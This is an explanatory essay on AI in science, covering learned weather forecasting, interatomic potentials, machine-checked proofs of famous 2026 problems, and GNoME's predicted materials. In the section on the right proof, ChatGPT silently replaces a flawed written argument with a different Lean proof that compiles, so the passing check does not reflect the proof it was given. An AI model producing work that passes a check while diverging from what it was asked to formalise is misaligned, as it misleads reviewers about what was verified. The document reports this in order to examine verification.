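A conventional forecast starts with observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft, ships and balloons. These cover the atmosphere unevenly, so forecasters use *data assimilation* to turn them into an *analysis*, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this by combining the observations with a short forecast made earlier. The more reliable source gets more weight. Suppose the earlier forecast puts a town at 14 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 16 °C with a typical error of 1 degree. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared error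 gives

(14/4 + 16/1) / (1/4 + 1) = 15.6 °C.

Assimilation does this for the whole atmosphere together, so a reading in one place also corrects the estimate for nearby places without instruments.

A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and steps the equations for air, heat and moisture forward a few minutes at a time. Small errors in the starting state grow, so forecasters run an *ensemble* of forecasts with slight variations. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict a storm in a town, the chance of a storm there is about 20%. ECMWF's physical model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its single high-resolution run, HRES, became the usual benchmark for new models.

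### How a learned model forecasts

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Most such networks learn from ERA5, ECMWF's *reanalysis*, which reconstructs decades of past weather by consistently applying data assimilation to old observations. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) explains how ECMWF trained its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The network takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. That prediction becomes the current state for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Errors build up over these steps, so after training the network on single steps, the team trained it on sequences of up to 12 steps in which it built on its own predictions.

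Learned weather models are trained on analyses, which are a physical model's forecasts corrected with observations. They can therefore become more accurate than the physical model, which they couldn't if they only copied its forecasts. But they don't have the laws of physics built in. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall, until ECMWF added a final layer to the network that prevents this.

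Google DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, was one of the first learned models to beat HRES on many standard scores. It gave a single forecast, and DeepMind had trained it to minimize the average squared error, which blurs the forecast. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error has a weak storm in both places. GenCast, which DeepMind published in 2024, avoids this blurring by starting from random noise and refining it into one possible state of the atmosphere. Different noise gives a different forecast, so running GenCast many times produces an ensemble.

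ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, takes a cheaper route, which Lang and Magnusson (2025) describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. It also adds noise but needs to run the network only once per step, because ECMWF trained it on a score for whole ensembles, the continuous ranked probability score. For an observed value y, the score is

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent forecasts from the model and E is the average over such forecasts. Lower is better. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the outcome, and the second gives credit for differences between forecasts. The average score is lowest when the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty, so a model gains nothing by blurring.

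### In daily operation

ECMWF put the single-forecast version of AIFS, its learned weather model, into operation in February 2025 and the ensemble version on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports that the learned ensemble beats the physical one on many measures, by up to 20% for surface temperature. The learned ensemble also produces forecasts over ten times faster and uses about 1,000 times less energy. Over a year of test forecasts, Lang and Magnusson found gains of up to 25% at higher altitudes, but the physical ensemble was still better for wind near the ground and for temperatures around 16 km up.

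The American weather agency, NOAA, runs a learned forecast, a learned ensemble, and a hybrid of the learned and physical ensembles. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that a learned 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing that the physical model needs. NOAA thinks its new systems may extend forecast range by up to 18 to 24 hours. Physical models had gained roughly a day of range per decade, so this would equal up to about ten years of their past progress.

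These savings leave out the computing used for training. Moldovan and colleagues trained the single-forecast AIFS in about three days, and it makes a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. Their description suggests they used 64 processors, in which case training took as much computing as about 110,000 forecasts. At four forecasts a day, ECMWF would need 75 years to make that many. An ensemble spreads the computing used for training over far more forecasts.

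### Why weather services adopted them quickly

The ERA5 dataset was public, covered the whole globe and went back decades, so companies such as Google, Huawei and Nvidia could start work immediately and train competitive models without running a weather service.

Developers of weather models also found out quickly whether a model worked. They can check a ten-day forecast against measurements from thousands of stations ten days later, and they can test a model even sooner on past years kept out of its training. Protein researchers had to wait two years between rounds of CASP, and a drug company may wait years for the result of one trial.

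ECMWF already collected observations, checked forecasts routinely and delivered them to national weather services, so it could add a learned model to an existing system. It ran AIFS, its learned model, four times a day from October 2023 as an experiment and made the results open to anyone. It still runs the learned and physical models side by side and lets forecasters choose between them, so they can try the new forecasts without giving up the ones they trust.

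### What the learned models still need

The learned models that weather services rely on have replaced only the last stage of a forecast. They still start from an analysis, which requires the observing network, data assimilation and a physical model. Jacobs reports that Daryl Kleist, deputy director of NOAA's modelling centre, credits much of the new models' skill to the analyses in their training data.

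ECMWF saw how strong this dependence is when it upgraded its physical model in May 2026. In tests, the upgrade changed the analysis enough to raise the first AIFS version's surface temperature errors by up to 20%, as Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. Retraining AIFS on several months of trial analyses from the new system removed the problem, except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic that probably occurred because the trial data included little winter weather.

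ECMWF is also trying to forecast without the analysis. Its AI-DOP prototype learns from observations alone and builds its starting state from the latest 30 hours of them, so it can issue a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes a related experiment in which a model of this type reconstructed 42 years of weather in one working day. The reconstruction had a coarser grid than ERA5 and made hurricanes too weak. ECMWF says ERA5 and its successor will remain the foundation for training AI models. If this approach succeeds, forecasters may rely less on the physical model, but they will still need satellites and weather stations as much as before.

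### Record-breaking weather

People most need forecasts of extreme weather, which is rare in any training archive. Lang and Magnusson describe two events from April 2025 that give conflicting evidence on how well learned models predict it. The learned ensemble AIFS ENS predicted the temperatures of a French heatwave more accurately than the physical ensemble, but it underestimated the rain from Storm Hans in the Alps by more than the physical ensemble did.

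*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, at every point on land outside Antarctica. It counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but HRES did better on the records at nearly all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the old record.

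Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell rewards a forecaster for predicting records all the time, because false alarms aren't counted. This problem is known as the *forecaster's dilemma*. Zhang and colleagues therefore added tests that count false alarms, and HRES won those too. Zhang then joined a second team to find out why studies disagree. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models with HRES on the records of 2022. HRES tended to win when only the days with records were scored. The learned models generally won on scores that focus on extremes but also count false alarms, because they missed more records but raised fewer false alarms than HRES. Those scores aren't neutral either, since one of them penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. The differences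 came mainly from forecasts that were systematically too high or too low, which statistical correction can often fix, and less from how well each model could tell which days would be extreme.

These learned models all give single forecasts that tend towards an average, which understates extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests ensembles from GenCast and FGN, a newer DeepMind model, against ECMWF's physical ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Three days ahead, FGN's probabilities for record heat scored 24% better than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's scored 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN. Averaging affected the physical forecasts too. HRES, a single run of the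 physical model, came closer to the records than the physical ensemble's average did, although both came from the same equations.

The size of the learned models' advantage depends on the forecasts they are compared with and on the reference data. A standard statistical correction of the physical ensemble closed more than half of its gap with FGN. The main comparison used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 heat records in that analysis and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the physical ensemble did better on some measures. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, though by smaller margins of 7% to 19% for records.

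The station data make it likely that the best learned ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physical ensemble did in 2022. The comparison covers only one kind of weather in one year, and ECMWF has since moved its physical ensemble to a finer grid. The results also do not show whether learned models would fail on heat far beyond any record.

### Storms and a warmer climate

Learned ensembles predict a tropical cyclone's path better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested them on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN gave the places where the storm went a higher probability than the physical ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. ERA5 itself understates cyclones' peak winds, and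 the two models kept this bias even after further training on ECMWF's sharper operational analyses. Learned models may also be weaker at predicting rare movements. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, by then an old model, predicted most cyclone tracks better than physical models but did worse on sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

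None of these tests shows how well a model forecasts a storm stronger than any in its training data. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues studied this with FourCastNet, an early learned model from Nvidia. Zhang and colleagues report that it forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included extreme storms like those being forecast. But GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions. The same point applies to the record tests, because they define records place by place. A temperature that London has never reached may be ordinary in Seville, so a model can forecast many local records without going beyond its training data.

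Climate change adds to the difficulty because learned models tend to do worse the further the test year is from their training years. This is manageable for daily forecasts, since each one starts from an analysis that already includes today's warmer air and sea, and weather services can retrain their models on recent years. A projection for 2080 has neither advantage, because it must describe a climate that nobody has observed, and researchers will have to wait decades to check it against observations.

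### Forces between atoms

Chemists and materials scientists use surrogates to simulate how atoms move. The simulation needs the force on every atom at every step, and a step covers only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Quantum-mechanical calculations supply good forces, but in the most common method the cost grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes each step about eight times as expensive. A *learned interatomic potential* instead estimates the energy that each atom contributes from the positions of its near neighbours. The program adds these contributions to get the total energy E and finds the force on atom i from the way E changes as the atom moves:

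Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the atom's position. Doubling the atoms now only doubles the work, so researchers can simulate far larger samples for far longer.

Researchers usually train these potentials on quantum calculations, so the potentials inherit any errors in those calculations. They can also go wrong for arrangements unlike the training examples, such as atoms pressed very close together or bonds that are breaking. Weather forecasts can be checked against the weather that follows, but no similar observations arrive to expose a potential's mistakes, so researchers usually compare its results with more quantum calculations. This tests whether the potential matches the simulation, but only a laboratory measurement can validate the simulation itself.

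### Weak baselines

Surrogates can also look faster than they are. Engineers and physicists simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations, and many papers claim that machine learning does this faster or better than standard methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method on such problems and found that 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline. They also found signs that researchers tend to leave unfavourable results unpublished.

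One way to get a weak baseline is to run the standard method at far higher accuracy than the learned one. Suppose a learned program simulates a two-dimensional flow in 1 second with an error of 2%, and a standard program takes 1,000 times as long with an error of 0.01%. Running the standard program on a grid eight times coarser in each direction, with time steps eight times longer, cuts the work by a factor of 8³, or 512, so the run takes about 2 seconds. With a typical method the error grows by a factor of 8², to 0.64%, which is still lower than the learned program's. In this fairer comparison, the learned program is only about twice as fast.

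The same arithmetic reduces ECMWF's figure of 1,000 times less energy. AIFS ENS uses a 31 km grid, and the physical ensemble uses a 9 km grid. Running the physical ensemble at 31 km would cut its energy use by a factor of roughly (31/9)³, or about 40, and AIFS ENS would then use about 25 times less energy. But the coarser physical ensemble would also be less accurate, and AIFS ENS is already more accurate than the 9 km version on many measures, so the saving at equal accuracy is probably well above a factor of 25.

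## Proofs found and checked by machine

A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is complete if somebody writes it out in enough detail, whereas users of a learned surrogate have to find out how far to trust its approximate answers. Mathematicians also need no laboratory, telescope or patients, so if physical experiments were the only thing slowing science down, AI should speed up mathematics more than any other field. During 2026 AI systems produced proofs on several famous problems, one of them in under a week, but mathematicians have so far learned little from the longest proof.

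### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Most of the AI results of 2026 rely on Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended. A Lean file contains a theorem and a proof in which every step follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even starts by writing a = 2k and b = 2m, using the definition of "even". It must then show that a + b is twice some whole number. That number is k + m, because 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) by the distributive law, which the proof cites from Lean's library. A proof written for people would skip this last step, but a Lean proof must include it or call a routine that supplies it.

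A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks that each step applies a permitted rule and that the steps together prove exactly the stated theorem. Because the kernel checks the whole proof, it catches mistakes made by the person, routine or AI model that wrote it. The kernel could itself have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Users must also confirm that the file adds no axioms and never uses the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

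Machine checking faced an extreme test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released some 17 million lines of Lean and no readable proof. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, all 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared full confidence in it. Alpöge admitted that his code was "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, but untidy code does not affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof.

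### The check as a training reward

The kernel's verdict can also be used to train AI. In *reinforcement learning*, a program attempts a task many times, receives a reward for each success, and adjusts its network to make the choices that led to success more likely. For proofs, the reward can be 1 if the kernel accepts an attempt and 0 if it does not, and the kernel decides within moments. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts at a problem. Training makes the steps in those two attempts more likely, so the next 100 attempts may include 10 successes, and the model can soon move on to harder problems. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) observes that the checker provides this verdict for free, while elsewhere AI companies have to pay human graders for it.

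This reward doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the proof. Gamburd therefore expects AI systems to produce proofs too long and complicated for anyone to understand in a lifetime. Developers could also reward readability, but they would need a way to measure it that is as reliable as the kernel and uses as little compute.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from this kind of reward. In 2024 it and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a silver medal. Both systems combined a language model with classic search methods, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). A year later an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six problems. It was a general reasoning model that used no tools and wrote its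 proofs in ordinary mathematical English, so three former medallists had to grade them. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that developers couldn't hire enough people to grade such proofs for training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025). OpenAI credited new general-purpose methods but did not publish the details.

General models moved on to research problems in 2026. The First Proof test uses problems that mathematicians have solved without posting the solutions online. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes its second round, in which expert referees passed a proof from at least one of four AI systems for seven of the ten problems. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists more prominent results, including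 OpenAI's May disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In July, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

AlphaProof searched for its proofs in Lean from the start, but for its largest results of 2026, OpenAI had a set of AI agents find a proof in ordinary language and then had a model write a Lean version.

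### OpenAI's claims from September to November 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth. OpenAI's proof constructs an initially smooth flow whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to formalise it in Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. By contrast, Klowden and Tao (2026) estimate in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that formalising a proof typically takes five to ten times as long as writing it.

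The written proof is 166 pages long. Gamburd puts the Lean version at 616,000 lines, and Liu puts it at about 230,000. The counts may differ because the same repository holds a proof about the related Euler equations. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which claim progress on 372 problems. Its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a manuscript. Liu counts about half of the results as unverified at release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company soon revised fourteen more. Liu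 adds that a proof-checking system from his circle of collaborators found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. He presents this as a selected success, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate. Outside checks matter here because an OpenAI manager had to retract a claim about ten Erdős problems in 2025.

OpenAI presented three more claimed results on 26 October. The one in mathematics is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI says the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. That conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction.

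The claim in computer science is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. ETH is the hypothesis that, in the worst case, every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, even if more slowly than 2^n. OpenAI's model produced an algorithm that supposedly solves 3-SAT in fewer steps than ETH allows.

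The claim in physics concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists use it with great success, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent mathematical object. Such a proof is half of another million-dollar problem. The other half, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles, and OpenAI has not solved it. The company gave its 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. A blog post on a Columbia University site, *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), complained that outsiders couldn't tell exactly what the company claimed to have proved.

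The evidence behind these claims, as of the latest reports in October and November 2026, is very uneven:

| Claim | Checked in Lean | View of outside experts | Known only from OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up | Yes | Mathematicians believe the theorem; the Clay Institute has not ruled on the prize | Nothing essential, though nobody is known to have read the written proof in full |
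| 722 manuscripts | Some | Varies by manuscript | Many of the results without a formal proof |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | Not reported | No verdict reported | The claim as a whole, though the manuscript is public |
| Disproof of ETH | Yes, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's | Review under way, led by the hypothesis's two authors and Ryan Williams of MIT | The paper's stronger bound |
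| Yang–Mills existence | Yes, in about a million lines | Five physicists accept that the formal theorem matches the problem | The written proof, which is unpublished |

The weaker ETH bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out.

### The right theorem

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but it may not be the theorem mathematicians care about. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which is unsolved, is that for every number N there is a larger number p such that p is prime and p + 2 is prime. If someone typed "or" instead of "and", the statement would follow from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean would accept that proof. The kernel cannot detect such a mistake, so people have to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

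Reviewers can usually check that a formalisation matches the original problem far faster than they could read the proof. The Yang–Mills committee took about two weeks. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how the committee members compared the Lean formalisation with the problem, said on 10 November that they were satisfied, and published the code. They added that they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

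The Navier–Stokes claim shows why the exact statement of a theorem matters. Liu notes that OpenAI's proof lets an outside force act on the fluid and says that this is not the unforced Millennium Problem, but the official description of the prize problem accepts a breakdown under a smooth outside force as one possible solution. Establishing what fluids do without an outside force still requires a different theorem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof of that theorem in November, and Liu reports that nobody had yet checked it independently.

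### The right proof

A Lean check can also leave the written proof unexamined. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They took the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and wrote a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, it returned a proof that compiled but used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the written proof was sound.

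The model receives a formal statement and a written proof, and revises its Lean code until Lean's kernel accepts it. No step compares the Lean proof with the written one, so the two can differ. If the written proof has an error, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. One concerns Lemma 8.6, which deals with an equation Nφ = F for functions that repeat in two directions. The lemma limits the size of the solution φ and its first m derivatives in terms of the derivatives of F. With ‖·‖ₘ for the largest value among a function and its derivatives up to order m, the paper has

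‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

while the closest Lean theorem has m + 5 in place of m + 4. The Lean version is weaker, because it needs control over one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both break F into waves of frequency k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the size of the wave at frequency k shrinks at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies this by up to |k|^m, and solving the equation can add another factor of |k|, which leaves |k|^−3. In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite if the terms shrink faster than |k|^−2, so m + 4 derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate, which needs the extra derivative to reach |k|^−4. By this arithmetic the written lemma also looks right, but the Lean code does not prove it.

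The second mismatch is larger. In one step, the paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region using only a measure of the fluid's speed there. The Lean version also uses a measure of how sharply the speed varies and reaches its bound by a different argument, so neither bound can easily replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Two differing estimates cannot show how far the proofs diverge overall, because the proofs could share a strategy and differ only in technical steps. But mathematicians reuse lemmas and methods as well as final theorems, and anyone who builds on a lemma from the paper has to check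 it as if no Lean version existed.

The paper also shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is in general harder than the halting problem, a standard example of a problem that no program can solve in every case. So no program can perfectly translate every possible text. People can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as the three authors did, though they found the work delicate and very slow. An AI model could instead translate the Lean proof back into English, but someone would then have to check that translation.

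### Understanding a proof

Mathematicians can trust a written proof and still not see why the theorem is true. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting but did not yet teach mathematicians much. A long proof can still be understood if someone can convey its main ideas. Gamburd mentions that Buckmaster explained his and Alpöge's machine-assisted work on a related problem to Tao in a half-hour telephone call.

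In his essay, Tao explains why understanding might now fall behind. The number of solved problems used to be a proxy for mathematicians' other goals, because solving a hard problem usually produced new techniques, trained students and led to better textbooks. AI can increase the number of solved problems without producing these other benefits. Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and incorporating it into the field's standard theory. AI has sped up the first two considerably. Tao expects it to improve at the third, although current models often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly.

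He doubts that authors and their tools can do much to speed up acceptance, because it happens in other people's minds. Even good AI writing could hinder it. When people write up a proof, details such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark tend to show readers which parts are hard and where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. The last stage is the slowest, and AI depends on it too, since models train on theories that mathematicians have already digested. The Yang–Mills proof, for example, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

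Some of the backlog already exists. Tao notes that a public database of Erdős problems holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has vouched for. In several cases, even the people who submitted the proof said they weren't qualified to judge it. By Amdahl's law, finding proofs faster cannot help much once the limit is how many proofs experts can absorb. If the experts in a field can absorb 50 long proofs a year, having machines supply 500 will not raise that number.

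Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, doubts that mathematicians will want to spend time digesting machine proofs, and expects AI to take over that work as well. He points to Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, which reported ideas that an AI had generated, as Tao disclosed. If the aim is a good explanation on paper, Tao's bottleneck may be temporary. But Weinreich also argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written themselves. If so, a machine-written explanation would not replace the missing understanding. Nobody has yet measured how much people learn from such explanations, and doing so would help a lot in judging how long the bottleneck will last.

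Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a stronger objection in their 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They opposed the plan to prove computer programs correct, and based their argument on how mathematicians work. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it, generalise it and use it in other work, and that a long formal verification nobody wants to read cannot go through this process. Tao accepts that a formal check can establish correctness and worries about the stages after it, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis deny that an unread check gives people good reason to believe the theorem at all.

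The events of 2026 count against the strict form of this objection. ENTER.CO reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. This confidence still rests partly on a social process, because mathematicians have used Lean for years and several groups have rebuilt its kernel. The objection is stronger for written proofs; the Navier–Stokes paper, for example, gains little from its Lean version until someone reads both.

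Mathematicians who welcome the results mostly agree that they don't yet understand them, and value the proofs as a starting point. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a proof the computer accepts will very probably satisfy him too, but that he still has to do the work. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Institute, called the Riemann announcement historic and expected the path to real understanding to be long and difficult. A formal proof helps because mathematicians can study it without fear of spending years on a false argument. This has worked for shorter results, such as OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture on distances, which nine mathematicians verified and explained. Nobody has yet explained any of the proofs that run to hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean.

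According to UA.News, OpenAI's mathematical advisory group wants AI companies to publish results in scientific repositories with Lean proofs, disclose how they chose the problems, and pay for experts to analyse the output. The first two measures would make the results easier to check, but only paying for experts would increase the number of people who can read them.

### Using a result

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so proving and checking could speed up without hitting a physical limit. The work then had to wait for people to state theorems precisely, read the proofs and use the results. How much this delay matters depends on what the results are used for.

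Sometimes the answer alone is enough. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, hundreds of papers rely on ETH. If the disproof stands, any conclusion that depends on the hypothesis loses its support, even if nobody understands the new algorithm. For Navier–Stokes, researchers mainly wanted the method, which a proof that nobody understands does not provide. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably give mathematicians new tools for complicated flows, which might improve models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft.

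Physicists may have less use for the Yang–Mills proof, because the theory's predictions already agree with experiments to great accuracy. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that the proof was a very important milestone but was unlikely to change how physicists work. He thought a proof of the mass gap might, because it could help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons, but he guessed that such a proof was still far off.

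## Predicted materials and confirmed materials

Materials science has nothing like Lean's kernel. A calculation can suggest that a new crystal should be stable, but somebody has to make and measure it to find out whether it exists, and search decades of journals to find out whether it is new. In 2023 one group announced hundreds of thousands of new materials. Other chemists disputed whether a robot had made any new ones.

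### From candidate to discovery

A candidate passes through six steps before anyone benefits from it:

- Computed stability: by calculation, the crystal has a lower energy than any mixture of other substances with the same atoms.
- Synthesis: someone combines the ingredients, usually with heat, and gets a product.
- Identification: measurements show what the product is.
- Novelty: a search finds no earlier report of it.
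- Useful property: it does something better than existing materials, such as conducting lithium ions in a battery.
- Manufacture: a company can make enough of it at a bearable cost.

Whether a compound is stable depends on how its energy compares with that of other materials its atoms could form. Suppose elements X and Y form one known compound, XY, with an energy 100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the pure elements. A candidate X₃Y could break down into XY and pure X, with half of the atoms in each, and this mixture has an energy of −50 meV per atom. If the calculated energy of X₃Y is −60 meV per atom, it is stable by 10 meV per atom, but at −40 it should decompose. Chemists call the boundary formed by the lowest-energy combinations the *convex hull*, and a stable compound lies on it.

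### GNoME

Google DeepMind built GNoME to find crystals on the convex hull, meaning those predicted to be stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of generating candidates. One swaps some or all of the atoms in a known crystal for other elements, which gave more than a billion candidates. The other starts from a chemical formula alone and tries 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

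A neural network that represents atoms as points, with links between neighbours, estimated each candidate's energy, and the program discarded those that looked unstable. The team then calculated the energies of the rest with density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical approximation, and added the results to the training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that DFT found stable rose from under 6% to over 80% with the structure as input, and from under 3% to 33% with only the formula. These "hit rates" measure how often the network's predictions matched a slower calculation, and they involve no laboratory work.

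GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to everything in earlier databases, but many of them compete with one another. For example, if one arrangement of X₃Y has an energy of −60 and another −65, only the second stays on the hull. After such structures were removed, 381,000 new crystals remained, compared with about 48,000 stable ones known from earlier experiments and calculations.

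Merchant and colleagues found that 736 structures in the main archive of experimental crystals matched ones GNoME had produced. Other researchers made these crystals independently. GNoME started from database snapshots of March 2021, and experimenters went on making crystals without its help. News reports and later papers often wrongly cite the 736 as crystals that laboratories made from GNoME's predictions. The matches are evidence that GNoME can predict crystals that exist, but not that it led anyone to make one. They also can't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of GNoME's other predictions.

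The energy calculations hold up fairly well. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) finds that a more accurate version of DFT reverses 13.0% of GNoME's stability verdicts, close to the 14.9% for the Materials Project, an older public database. The doubts concern the later steps. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates were novel, credible and useful all at once. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) screened 554,054 GNoME structures on or very near the hull with a model trained to recognise crystals that chemists could make, and only 92,310 passed.

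### How chemists identify a powder

Most of the argument turns on *X-ray powder diffraction*. A chemist shines X-rays of wavelength λ on a powder, and layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect them strongly only at an angle θ where

λ = 2d · sin θ.

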